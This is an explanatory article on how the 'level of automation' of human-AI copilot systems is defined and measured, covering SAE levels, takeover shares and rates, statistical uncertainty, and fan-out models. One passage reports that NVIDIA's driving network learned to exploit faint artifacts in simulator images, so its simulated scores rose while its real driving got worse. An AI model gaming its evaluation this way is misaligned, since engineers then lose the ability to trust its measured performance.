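# Level of automation as an objective for human-AI copilots: measuring how often humans must take over

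## Copilots, takeovers and two meanings of "level of automation"

In a copilot system, a machine and a person share control of a task, and the person can override the machine. Examples include driver-assistance features in cars, many robots in training, some insulin pumps, and software agents that act on a user's computer. Engineers often judge such a system by the share of time it runs without the person stepping in, which some call the "level of automation". This meaning is easy to confuse with an older one, in which the phrase refers to a category of design.

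*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a driving experiment that shows the basic arrangement. People sat at a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals while a learning program drove a simulated car to a set destination, past moving traffic, traffic cones and warning triangles. The program controlled the steering, acceleration and brakes while the person watched, hands near the wheel. If the car seemed to be heading for trouble, the person took over by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. The system recorded what the person did as a demonstration for the program to learn from. Once the person stopped intervening, the program drove again.

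The rule by which the program chooses its next action is its policy, usually a trained neural network. A takeover, or intervention, is a period in which the person's actions replace the machine's. Supervision is what the person does the rest of the time, which is to watch the car and decide at every step whether to step in. Li and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a switch:

$$\hat{a} = I\,a_h + (1 - I)\,a_n$$

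Here $a_n$ is the program's action, $a_h$ is the person's, and $I$ equals 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The car carries out $\hat{a}$, so each action comes from either the program or the person. Other systems blend the two, for example by letting a driver and a lane-keeping motor push on the steering wheel at once. Writers use "shared control" for both designs, but only with switching is it clear who was driving at a given moment.

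Li and colleagues treat the whole drive as the product of a mixed policy, which combines the program's actions with the person's. If the car arrives safely, the program may have driven well, or the person may have taken over several times to keep the car safe.

The word "copilot" doesn't quite fit this scene. In an aircraft, the co-pilot works under the pilot, who makes the critical decisions and has final responsibility. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a *Communications of the ACM* opinion article on the metaphor, lists helping to monitor the situation and taking over tasks when needed among the co-pilot's duties. In the simulator, the human has those duties but keeps the pilot's authority.

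### Level of automation as a design category

The older meaning concerns how designers divide a job between a person and a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At the lowest level, the person does everything. As the levels rise, the computer goes from offering a set of options to recommending one, then to carrying it out if the person approves, then to carrying it out unless the person objects. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone.

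The simulated car is near the level of the scale at which the computer acts unless the person objects. Its level is the same whether the person objects every ten seconds or never, because the scale describes only what the person and the computer are each allowed to do.

A single scale of automation levels doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a car approaching a cyclist, these would be detecting the cyclist, predicting the cyclist's path, deciding to brake and braking. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital system might diagnose a patient without human help but leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor.

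Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, combine stages and levels into a ranking they call the degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work within a stage, or if it also does a later stage. But researchers have no agreed way to rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a later stage.

In driving, the familiar categories come from *J3016* (2021), a standard for describing driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines six levels, which differ in the duties the system handles while a feature is on.

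| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback if the system cannot continue | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who must be ready to respond | Limited conditions |
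| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human driver could drive |

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do. SAE International states that no practical set of tests could establish a feature's level, and that poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for responding to the car's requests. A prototype meant for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver sits behind the wheel and intervenes when necessary. SAE International also rules out fractions such as "Level 2.5" because they would blur the division of duties that the levels are meant to clarify.

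### Level of automation as a measured share

Li and colleagues use "level of automation" differently, to mean something that changes during training and that an observer can measure. One of their training goals is for the program to "maximize the level of automation and reduce human intervention". The takeover share is the fraction of time or steps under human control, and the autonomous share is the rest. If a person drives for 6 minutes of an hour-long session, the takeover share is 10% and the autonomous share is 90%.

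Robotics researchers now routinely record such figures. *I3L* (2026), a paper on robots that move around and handle objects, reports both the fraction of recorded frames under human control and the number of separate takeovers. The two measures can diverge because one long rescue may take as much time as twenty short corrections.

A system with a low design level can have a very high autonomous share. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 feature, so the person behind the wheel is responsible for the car at all times. Yet TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes owners who rely on it for nearly all their driving. That percentage measures how much owners use the feature, not how often they correct it. Richman's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (2026) gives a more direct example,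 a Model 3 owned by a salesman of laser-sensing equipment. Measured by distance, the autonomous share over those miles was 100%, while the design level was still 2. This is one enthusiast's record and a poor guide to what other owners would experience, but it shows that even a 100% autonomous share does not imply a high design level.

A system with a high SAE level can also have a small autonomous share. SAE International's standard includes the example of an ordinary car with a Level 4 parking feature. The driver gets out near a car park, and the car drives in and parks itself. The human drives the rest of the trip, so the autonomous share of the whole journey might be tiny. The SAE level describes a feature while it is on, whereas the share depends on what the analyst counts as the total.

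People confuse the two meanings partly because the levels are numbered. Levels that run from 0 to 5 look like a scale, and it is natural to assume that a car moves up it as it needs less help. SAE International says that the numbers are labels and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that people still treat them as a ranking. They also point out that some newer Level 2 systems can start lane changes on their own and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. From the driver's seat, such a system is hard to tell from Level 3, although at Level 2 the driver must still watch the road.

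Product names and news coverage add to the problem. Kim and colleagues cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The survey shows how little of the distinction reaches the public, but it measured only beliefs about what was on sale, so it cannot show that the SAE levels caused the mistake.

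The confusion is also understandable because a company that wants to sell a Level 4 car has to reduce the need for takeovers during testing, so a rising autonomous share is some evidence that it is getting closer to that goal. But a Level 2 feature, whatever its autonomous share, becomes a Level 4 one only when the manufacturer gives the system the duties that the driver had before, including bringing the car to safety when something fails.

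### Who starts a handover

The autonomous share also depends on who can switch control, which human-factors researchers call invocation authority. According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, this authority can belong to the human operator, the computer, or both, in which case each suggests changes for the other to approve.

In the driving simulator, the person starts every takeover. The same is true of HG-DAgger, a training method covered in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), in which an expert intervenes when the robot's policy performs poorly. The takeover share therefore depends on the person as well as the machine, so the same policy can score differently under different supervisors. A nervous supervisor will step in sooner than a relaxed one, and a distracted supervisor may not step in at all.

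In other designs, the machine requests help. A Level 3 car issues a request to intervene when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, such as when emergency workers are diverting traffic around a crash. A robot may do the same when it has low confidence in its next action. The share then depends on how well the machine detects its own difficulties. If a policy fails without detecting the failure, it makes no request, and the failure does not affect the score unless the person steps in unprompted.

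Handovers can also follow a fixed rule, such as a boundary on a map or a threshold on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty. The designer chooses the threshold and so partly determines the takeover share. Raising the uncertainty threshold reduces the number of handovers even if the policy has not improved.

Many real systems combine these arrangements. The driver of a Level 3 car can take control without waiting for a request, and SAE International expects the car to hand it over. A Level 4 car may delay the switch for safety, for example until it has finished a tight curve. If a log records only who was in control, analysts can't tell whether the person was responding to a request or stepping in unprompted to rescue the system, so they also need to know what triggered each takeover.

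### Acting and watching

A takeover share counts acting. It does not count watching, and in many copilot systems watching is most of the job.

The difference shows in how robotics researchers store their data. In *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), a human teacher can correct a robot as it works, and the record of each step includes the robot's action, the teacher's action and a marker that is 1 if the teacher intervened and 0 if not. When the marker is 0, the entry for the teacher's action is empty, whether the teacher was watching the robot's arm closely with a hand on the controls or looking away.

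SAE International treats watching as part of driving. Its definition of "supervise" covers monitoring the feature, responding when it does something inappropriate and completing the rest of the driving. A chart of the levels in its magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), describes users of features up to Level 2 as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

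In one of the standard's examples, a driver stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key while a Level 2 feature steers it into a parking space. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go and the car stops. When no dog appears, as is usual, the car parks without interruption and the autonomous share is 100%. The driver still has to watch for dogs, children and other cars the whole time, because the feature relies on a human to do so.

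Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. With a copilot, the human's work changes from operating to monitoring, which is not rest. An article in Communications of the ACM cites a classic experiment in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour while waiting for rare events. It also cites research linking jobs with heavy monitoring and little direct activity to high stress and poor health. These findings come from monitoring tasks in general, so they do not establish how tiring any particular copilot is, but they are a good reason not to assume that a low takeover share means a light workload.

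A passenger in a Level 4 car and the driver of a Level 2 car may both travel for an hour without touching the controls. The autonomous share is the same for both, but only the passenger is free to read a book.

### Share, workload and safety

Judging a copilot system therefore involves three separate quantities: autonomous share, human workload and safety. The autonomous share can be calculated from a log of who was in control. Human workload is the effort the system demands of the person, including watching and staying ready as well as taking over. Safety concerns crashes, injuries and other harm. A safety measurement must specify whether it covers the machine alone or the machine and person together, because their combined record can be much better than the machine's would be alone.

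Experimenters have long measured some of these outcomes separately from the design. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people carried out a simulated control task under several divisions of labour between person and computer. The researchers set the level of automation in advance, then measured the resulting workload, performance and awareness of the situation.

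The three quantities do not always change together. If a better policy makes fewer mistakes, the autonomous share and safety may both rise while the workload hardly changes, since the person still has to watch for the remaining mistakes. If a tired supervisor stops paying attention, the autonomous share may also rise because nobody is correcting the machine, but the workload falls and the risk of a crash increases.

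## How the share of time without a human takeover is calculated

The calculation starts with a log of who was in control at every time step, such as the switch $I$ in the driving experiment by Li and colleagues. Write $h_t$ for its value at step $t$, with 1 for the person and 0 for the machine. Suppose the log has $T$ steps and runs at $f$ steps per second. The takeover share is the fraction of steps with a 1:

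$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The autonomous share is $1 - S$. To count takeovers, an analyst looks for the places where the mark changes from 0 to 1, and adds one if the log begins with the person in control:

$$K = h_1 + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (1 - h_{t-1})\,h_t$$

The mean duration of a takeover, $\bar d$, is the total time under human control divided by the count. The takeover frequency, $\lambda$, is the count divided by the total running time:

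$$\bar d = \frac{1}{fK}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \qquad\qquad \lambda = \frac{fK}{T}$$

Multiplying the two gives back the share, $S = \lambda \bar d$.

Suppose two systems each run for 100 minutes. People take over from system A ten times, for six seconds each time, and from system B once, for five minutes.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover count | 10 | 1 |
| Total time under human control | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
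| Mean duration | 6 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Takeover frequency | 6 per hour | 0.6 per hour |
| Takeover share | 1% | 5% |
| Autonomous share | 99% | 95% |

A has the higher autonomous share, but B interrupts its user a tenth as often. Someone trying to work during the journey might prefer B, while a company that pays remote drivers by the minute might prefer A.

### Averages over episodes and pooled shares

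Robotics researchers usually collect data in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. They can then calculate a share for each episode and average the results, or pool all the steps and calculate a single share. The appendix to *I3L* contains a formula of each kind. For the main results, the researchers first calculate a share for each episode $e$:

$$F_e = \frac{1}{M_e}\sum_{t} \tilde h_{e,t}$$

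Here $M_e$ is the number of video frames that human annotators assigned to some part of the task, and $\tilde h$ is the takeover mark after a filter has removed very short takeovers. The researchers average $F_e$ over the episodes of a task, then average over tasks, giving each task equal weight. For a comparison of three human operators, they pool instead, adding up all the episodes an operator has recorded so far:

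$$F^{\text{cum}} = \frac{\sum_e \sum_t h_{e,t}}{\sum_e T_e}$$

Averaging the shares from each episode can give a very different answer from pooling the time across episodes. Suppose a person is in control for 10 seconds of a 20-second episode and 18 seconds of a 180-second episode. The human-control shares are 50% and 10%, which average 30%, but the pooled share is 28 seconds out of 200, or 14%. The average describes a typical attempt, while the pooled share describes the robot's working time. They differ most when episode length is correlated with difficulty, for example because operators cut failing attempts short.

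A running total also responds slowly to improvement. One operator's cumulative takeover share in *I3L* was 34.6% after the first round of training and 19.9% after the third. If the three rounds were equally long, the share in the second and third rounds averaged about 13%.

The filter drops any takeover shorter than 15 frames, which is half a second at 30 frames per second, but keeps those frames in the denominator. If someone corrected a robot twenty times in an 80-second episode, for 0.4 seconds each time, they would have controlled it for 10% of the episode, yet the filtered takeover share would be zero. The filter can remove accidental touches, but it can also hide a robot's need for frequent small corrections. The pooled formula has no filter, so the two figures would differ even for a single episode.

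Hardware settings can lower the share of time without a takeover by making every takeover longer. One of the robots in *I3L* stays under human control for half a second after the operator lets go, and another for 0.3 seconds, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't hand control back by mistake.

### NVIDIA's six-second rule

A simulation may have no real takeovers to time. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network at the chip company NVIDIA that steered a car using images from a single camera. The researchers first tested it on recorded video from about 100 miles of driving in New Jersey. The simulator altered each frame to show roughly what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and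 immediately put the car back.

Since nobody took over, the team had to assume a duration. They chose six seconds, as the time a person would need to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering mode. With $N$ interventions in a test of $T_s$ seconds, their formula is:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6N}{T_s}\right) \times 100$$

Ten interventions in 600 seconds, their own example, give an autonomy of 90%.

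The formula deducts the same amount for every intervention, so it expresses takeover frequency as a percentage. Each additional intervention per minute lowers the result by ten percentage points, and above ten interventions per minute the result is negative, which a true share of time cannot be.

The rule gives 99% for system A, which matches the measured share because A's takeovers happen to last six seconds. For system B, it gives 99.9% instead of the measured 95%. B now ranks above A, although the logs are unchanged.

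The same team used actual time when they tested the car on the road, and reported that it steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The paper's two kinds of autonomy percentage aren't directly comparable, because one is based on an assumed duration and the other on a measured duration.

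*AutoDRIVE* (2022), a technical report that includes a simulated self-driving vehicle, reuses the six-second constant with a different justification. It describes six seconds as the standard time for "an average unaware human to intervene", which is a delay before the takeover, while the machine is still driving. Bojarski and colleagues had meant the length of the takeover itself. The change did not affect the *AutoDRIVE* result, because the vehicle completed its laps without interventions and scored 100%, but it would matter for a vehicle that needed help.

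A fixed duration is accurate if the system enforces it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a training method in which the person who takes over provides actions for the next ten steps, or one second. When a real person supervised a simulated car, they controlled 2,900 of 10,000 training steps, which is a takeover share of 29%, or about 290 one-second corrections. The count $K$ could be much lower, because back-to-back corrections count as one takeover.

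Li and colleagues' training penalty is also closer to a count of takeovers than to a share of time. They apply it only at the first step of each takeover, and it grows with the difference between the person's action and the program's. System A would therefore incur ten penalties and system B one, however long the person drove after taking over. They say they aim to maximise the level of automation, but the penalty discourages the program from triggering takeovers without discouraging long ones.

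### What to divide by

A count of takeovers means little without a measure of how much the system was used, which Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call exposure in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Exposure might be miles for a car, hours of work for a robot, or calls to outside software for an AI agent. When collections of incident reports lack this information, they use the reports only to classify causes and do not calculate failure rates.

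The choice of exposure can change the result a lot. Suppose system B is a car that drives itself at 60 miles per hour for 95 minutes, and the person takes over for five minutes to drive through roadworks at 12 miles per hour. The car covers 95 miles on its own and the person covers one, so the autonomous share is 95% by time and 99% by distance. If the person had taken over on a fast part of the route, the share by distance would have been lower. Measuring by time has a different weakness, because a car waiting at a red light adds to its autonomous share without doing anything difficult.

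The share of steps without a takeover equals the share of time without one if all steps are equally long, as they are in most simulators. A software agent's steps might range from a single click to an hour-long calculation.

The share of tasks completed without a takeover can vary even when the autonomous share of time stays the same. If the 100 minutes consist of ten equal trips, system A's ten takeovers could be spread one per trip, leaving no trip free of takeovers, or all happen on one trip, leaving nine free. A's autonomous share is 99% either way. The share of tasks without any takeover is more useful to someone who wants to leave a robot alone with a job, since even one takeover means somebody had to be there.

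NVIDIA's later paper, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), describes mean distance between failures as its most important measure. This is the average distance the car can steer before a person must take control to avoid danger. It is the inverse of takeover frequency, so calculating it requires no assumption about how long each takeover lasts. The definition of a failure in simulation also changed, from being more than a metre from the centre of the lane in 2016 to touching a lane boundary with any wheel by 2020. In a wide lane, a car could fail under the 2016 definition but not the 2020 one.

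### Planned, needless and missed takeovers

Some takeovers have little to do with the machine's mistakes. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006), which proposed a set of shared measures for robotics, uses the word "intervention" only for unplanned interactions. If the driver of system B always meant to drive through the roadworks, an analyst might leave those five minutes out of the calculation entirely, which would raise B's autonomous share from 95% to 100%. The higher figure is a fair measure of how well the system does the part of the job it was designed for, but it is misleading as a measure of how much of a journey the owner will have to drive.

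The 2016 NVIDIA road test excluded turns and lane changes from the calculation, and the 2020 figures cover only divided highways, excluding places where they split or merge. California's road-test reports use a narrower rule and include only disengagements for technical failures or safety concerns.

Even among unplanned takeovers, a log shows only what the person did. The number of takeovers in the log is related to the number that the machine needed by simple bookkeeping:

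$$K = K_{\text{needed}} - K_{\text{missed}} + K_{\text{needless}}$$

A supervisor can miss a necessary takeover, or take over when the machine would have worked safely without help. If the supervisor misses five of the ten takeovers that system A needs, A's autonomous share rises from 99% to 99.5% and its takeover frequency halves. Needless takeovers make a system look worse than it is, but many are sensible. When a child is standing near the kerb, a driver may brake early because it would be dangerous to wait and see whether the car stops.

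To separate needed takeovers from needless ones, an analyst has to work out what would have happened if the person had not taken over. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation. NVIDIA's simulator could do this with recordings from real drives, but only while the simulated car stayed close to the recorded path, because the cameras had recorded the scene only from that path. A takeover changes the car's path, so the most important moments may be the hardest to replay. Steinfeld and colleagues suggested a simpler check, in which someone rates each interruption of the operator and counts those that were not critical.

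Simulated results can also diverge from real driving. In mid-2019, the distance between failures in NVIDIA's simulator kept growing while the real car's driving became less stable. The team found that the network had learned to use faint distortions in the altered images, which revealed where the human driver had gone. Because the team chose designs by their simulator scores, it had in effect selected networks that exploited the simulator's flaws. After the team retrained the network to follow lane centres marked by people, the real car drove well again.

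Late takeovers are another source of error. Li and colleagues observed that people often take over some time after the faulty action, so the log counts steps as autonomous when the machine was already going wrong. The delay can be much longer if a robot has to ask for help. Steinfeld and colleagues divide it into the time for the request to arrive and the time the operator needs to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. If a robot stands still for two minutes waiting for an operator, the log may count those two minutes as autonomous.

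### Help without control

People can help a machine without controlling it. Steinfeld and colleagues distinguish physical help, such as freeing a stuck robot, from mental help, such as making a decision or interpreting a camera image. An operator who tells a robot which of two doorways to use has helped it, but $h_t$ stays at 0 if the robot does the driving.

The ratio of operator time to robot time includes some of the work that operators do outside takeovers. If an operator spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then travels for an hour on its own, the ratio is 1 to 12, but the takeover share for that hour is zero. The ratio is better for planning staff costs, though it still depends on what counts as operator time. It differs from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its work suffers.

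Conversely, a log can show human control while a program does most of the work. In the simulated tasks in *I3L*, a person pressed a key to interrupt the robot, and a script then planned and carried out the correction. The person decided when to step in and when to hand back control, but the length of the takeover depended largely on the script's speed.

### Difficult routes and cautious supervisors

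Even a carefully defined takeover rate depends on where the machine works. Suppose one car needs 1 takeover per hour on motorways and 10 per hour in town, while a second car needs 0.8 and 8. The second car is better in both places. But if the first spends 90 of its 100 test hours on motorways and the second spends 90 of its 100 in town, the first has 190 takeovers and the second has 728, which makes the first look better. To compare them fairly, the rates for both cars should be averaged over the same mix of roads. With equal time on each kind of road, the first car needs 5.5 takeovers per hour and the second needs 4.4.

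Differences that seem minor to a person can affect a machine's performance. NVIDIA's team prepared a car for a public demonstration in Las Vegas during unusually rainy weather, using data from the demonstration course. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when workers changed the fences and banners around the course, so the team had to retrain it on site.

The figure similarly depends on the supervisor's threshold for intervening, which is unwritten when the supervisor is human. Cai and colleagues sometimes used a trained network instead, so they had to specify exactly when it should take over. In the driving task, it took over if a forecast of the next ten steps contained a crash or a departure from the road, or if the car was too slow. In two robot-arm tasks, it took over if the forecast score for the next ten steps fell below 1 for wiping a table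 or 2 for placing a ring on a peg. Higher thresholds would have meant more takeovers.

In *I3L*, three operators each supervised a robot arm hanging mugs on a rack for 25 episodes in the first round, and their takeover shares were 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4%. Caution may not be the only reason for the difference. The operators had different amounts of experience, and a less practised person might take longer over the same correction. The robot may also have started from harder positions with one operator than with another. Still, a twofold difference between supervisors is as large as many of the improvements researchers hope to measure, so a before-and-after comparison should use the same supervisors or enough of them for their differences to average out.

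### Uncertainty when takeovers are few

Good systems need few takeovers, which makes the takeover rate hard to estimate. If takeovers occur independently and at a constant average rate, the count over a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. An analyst who observes $K$ takeovers can then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the expected count. The lower end is the expected count that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing $K$ or more takeovers, and the upper end is the expected count that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing $K$ or fewer.

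For system A's ten takeovers, the interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 takeovers, or 2.9 to 11 per hour. For system B's single takeover, it runs from 0.025 to 5.6, or about 0.015 to 3.3 per hour. The evidence that A needs takeovers more often is fairly strong, even though the intervals overlap slightly. If both systems had the same rate, the eleven takeovers would split at least as unevenly as ten to one about 1.2% of the time.

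NVIDIA's 2020 report describes a drive from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 km, with one highway intervention. That trip alone is compatible with an average anywhere from one intervention per 230 km to one per 51,000 km. Bojarski and colleagues give an average of about 500 km between interventions for the best version of the system. At that average, about a quarter of trips this long would have at most one intervention, so the result was good but not surprising.

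If there are no takeovers at all, a shortcut gives the upper limit. When each of $N$ independent attempts has a probability $p$ of needing a takeover, the chance that none does is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This "rule of three" is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. With a Poisson model, $N$ can also be a number of miles or hours, and the result is then an upper limit on the takeover frequency.

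NVIDIA's early tests show why the rule is useful. The 2016 paper reports a 10-mile drive on the Garden State Parkway, a New Jersey highway, with no interventions. By the rule of three, the true intervention rate could have been as high as 0.3 per mile, or one every 3.3 miles. The 2020 report says early versions of the system averaged about 10 km, or 6 miles, between interventions on that highway. A car with that average would complete 10 miles without help about one time in five.

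For small samples, the exact formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate slightly lower than the rule does. *I3L*'s retrained robot made microwave popcorn in all 25 of its test runs, which gives a limit of 11% by the exact formula and 12% by the rule.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule to compare options may mix two methods. Suppose one robot has no takeovers in ten hours and another has one in the same time. The rule gives the first an upper limit of 0.3 per hour, while simple division gives the second an estimate of 0.1 per hour. Comparing these figures would make the robot with no takeovers look worse. The paper adds that combining several such limits makes the total more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

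### Clustered takeovers

All these formulas assume that takeovers are independent and happen at a constant rate, but often neither is true. Low sun may impair a camera's view for half an hour, or one badly marked junction may cause a takeover every time the car passes. Takeovers then come in clusters, and the count varies more than a Poisson model predicts, which is called overdispersion.

Pan and colleagues list this problem among their main challenges for records of AI systems in use, and recommend a correction called quasi-Poisson. An analyst estimates the ratio of the variance to the mean, then multiplies the standard error by the square root of that ratio. If the variance is four times the mean, the standard error doubles. For system A's ten takeovers, it rises from about 3.2 to 6.3, more than half the count. If all ten happened in a single stretch of roadworks, they are effectively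 one unlucky event, and the apparent difference between A and B may disappear.

The rule of three fails in the same way when takeovers cluster. A log with no takeovers has no clusters either, so $3/N$ is an upper limit on the rate of clusters. If a typical cluster contains five takeovers, the upper limit on the rate of takeovers is $15/N$. Repeating a route causes a related problem, because a thousand miles on one familiar commute amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

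The rate also changes over time because engineers keep updating the software. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) analyzes disengagement records from four makers of self-driving cars with a Poisson model whose rate can change, and adjusts for how far the cars drove in each period. Pan and colleagues treat a software update as a repair, after which older evidence may no longer apply. A company that adds up miles from several versions gets a larger $N$, but the limit it calculates may not describe the version now on the road.

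The share is even easier to misjudge than the count. At 30 steps per second, system B's 100 minutes contain 180,000 steps. Treating each step as an independent trial would give a takeover share of 5% with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. But the 9,000 steps under human control all belong to one takeover, and without it the share would have been zero. A better method is to repeatedly draw whole drives or episodes at random from the log, recalculate the share each time and see how much it varies. If the log contains only one drive, every draw is the same, so the analyst needs more data.

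## Why designers try to raise the share: models of human attention and cost

A machine that needs a person only 5% of the time is useful mainly because of what the person can do with the other 95%. Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, based a set of measures on this idea in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called robots that need no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They wanted robots that do what people ask while needing as little human attention as possible.

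Designers who try to raise the autonomous share treat human attention as the scarce resource. A company can buy more robots, but each operator can work through only one difficult problem at a time. If a robot needs less attention, its operator can search camera images for disaster survivors or run a second robot. They want a higher share because it lets each person get more done.

### Neglect time and fan-out

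Olsen and Goodrich illustrate their measures with a simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, then stops. The longer the user ignores the robot, the more likely it is to have stopped, so its average effectiveness falls. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long the user can ignore the robot before its effectiveness falls below the designer's minimum acceptable level. Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, because a robot in a dense wood will stop sooner.

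Interaction effort, $IE$, is what the user must put in to get a robot working well again. In the simplest version of the model, it is the time this takes. The user has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Most of this is thinking, which researchers can't time directly.

A full cycle of interaction and neglect lasts $IE + NT$, and the user is busy with the robot for $IE$ of it. That fraction is the robot attention demand, $RAD$. The rest is the user's free time, $FT$. Fan-out, $FO$, is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once, which in this model is the number of interactions that fit into one cycle:

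$$RAD = \frac{IE}{IE + NT} \qquad FT = 1 - RAD \qquad FO = \frac{1}{RAD} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

Suppose a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. Its attention demand is 10%, its user has 90% free time, and the fan-out is 10. If engineers make the robot more capable and double its neglect time to 18 minutes, the fan-out rises to 19. If they instead design a clearer screen that halves the interaction effort to 30 seconds, the fan-out also rises to 19, because it depends only on the ratio of the two times.

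If the person pays attention only during takeovers, the attention demand equals the takeover share $S$, and the fan-out is $1/S$. This explains why designers care so much about the last few percentage points of the autonomous share. Raising it from 50% to 55% increases the fan-out from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 90% to 95% increases the fan-out from 10 to 20.

That calculation doesn't work for the driver of a Level 2 car, who has to keep watching the road. The attention demand is close to 100% and the fan-out close to 1, whatever the autonomous share is. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring how much attention a robot leaves free by giving its user a second task, such as counting birds' nests along the route. If a new design lets people find more nests without slowing the robot down, it has reduced the attention demand.

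### Racing simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the model in *Fan-out* (2004). They first measured neglect time by placing simulated robots at random in a maze and timing how long each one made progress, but the results were much too high. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots before the robots reached dead ends, and set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

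The researchers therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, $AT$, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their amended formula uses interaction time, $IT$, and the fraction $O$ of that time during which the robot keeps working:

$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT} \qquad\qquad AT = O \cdot IT + NT$$

$O$ is 1 for a car, which keeps moving while its driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot that stands still while a technician sets it up. In the example with 9 minutes of neglect and 1 minute of interaction, the amended fan-out is 10 if the robot works during the interaction and 9 if it doesn't. The person can look after ten robots in either case, but in the second, one of them is always standing still.

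In Olsen and Wood's early tests, some paid volunteers didn't seriously try. They then held races with cash prizes. Eight people each ran eight races, in which they had 18 robots available to find 10 targets in a maze. The three types of robot had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently.

| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Mean activity time | Mean fan-out | Calculated interaction effort |
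|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps heading for its goal | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | Plans a way round, as far as its sensors reach | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

Under the model, interaction effort depends on the controls, so it should be the same for all three robots, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the researchers could not observe effort, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, measured as the average number of robots in motion. That ratio is roughly the average gap between commands. The races therefore showed that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had, so more robots could work at once when each did more per command, as expected if human attention were the bottleneck.

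Another set of races used a smaller display, which forced people to scroll around the maze. The calculated effort rose by about a quarter for the bounce and plan robots, but by 46% for the simple ones. With a fan-out of 1.12, people were almost driving a single simple robot by hand, and they spent most of their effort entering commands. The model therefore fits worst when one person is busy with one machine, which is how many copilot systems work.

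### Attention and performance

Neglect time depends on how much decline in performance the designer will accept. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured this decline. In the study, 40 students guided simulated robots and had to turn away at intervals to do arithmetic or run another robot. Some students used a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some set a series of points for it to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect, the robots following a series of points were still working at about 40% of capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped.

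Eight people then drove a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as the second task. Junction-by-junction instructions produced better performance while the person was paying attention, but that performance declined faster. Neither way of giving instructions was best for both the operator's workload and the robot's performance, so a designer would have to choose which to favor.

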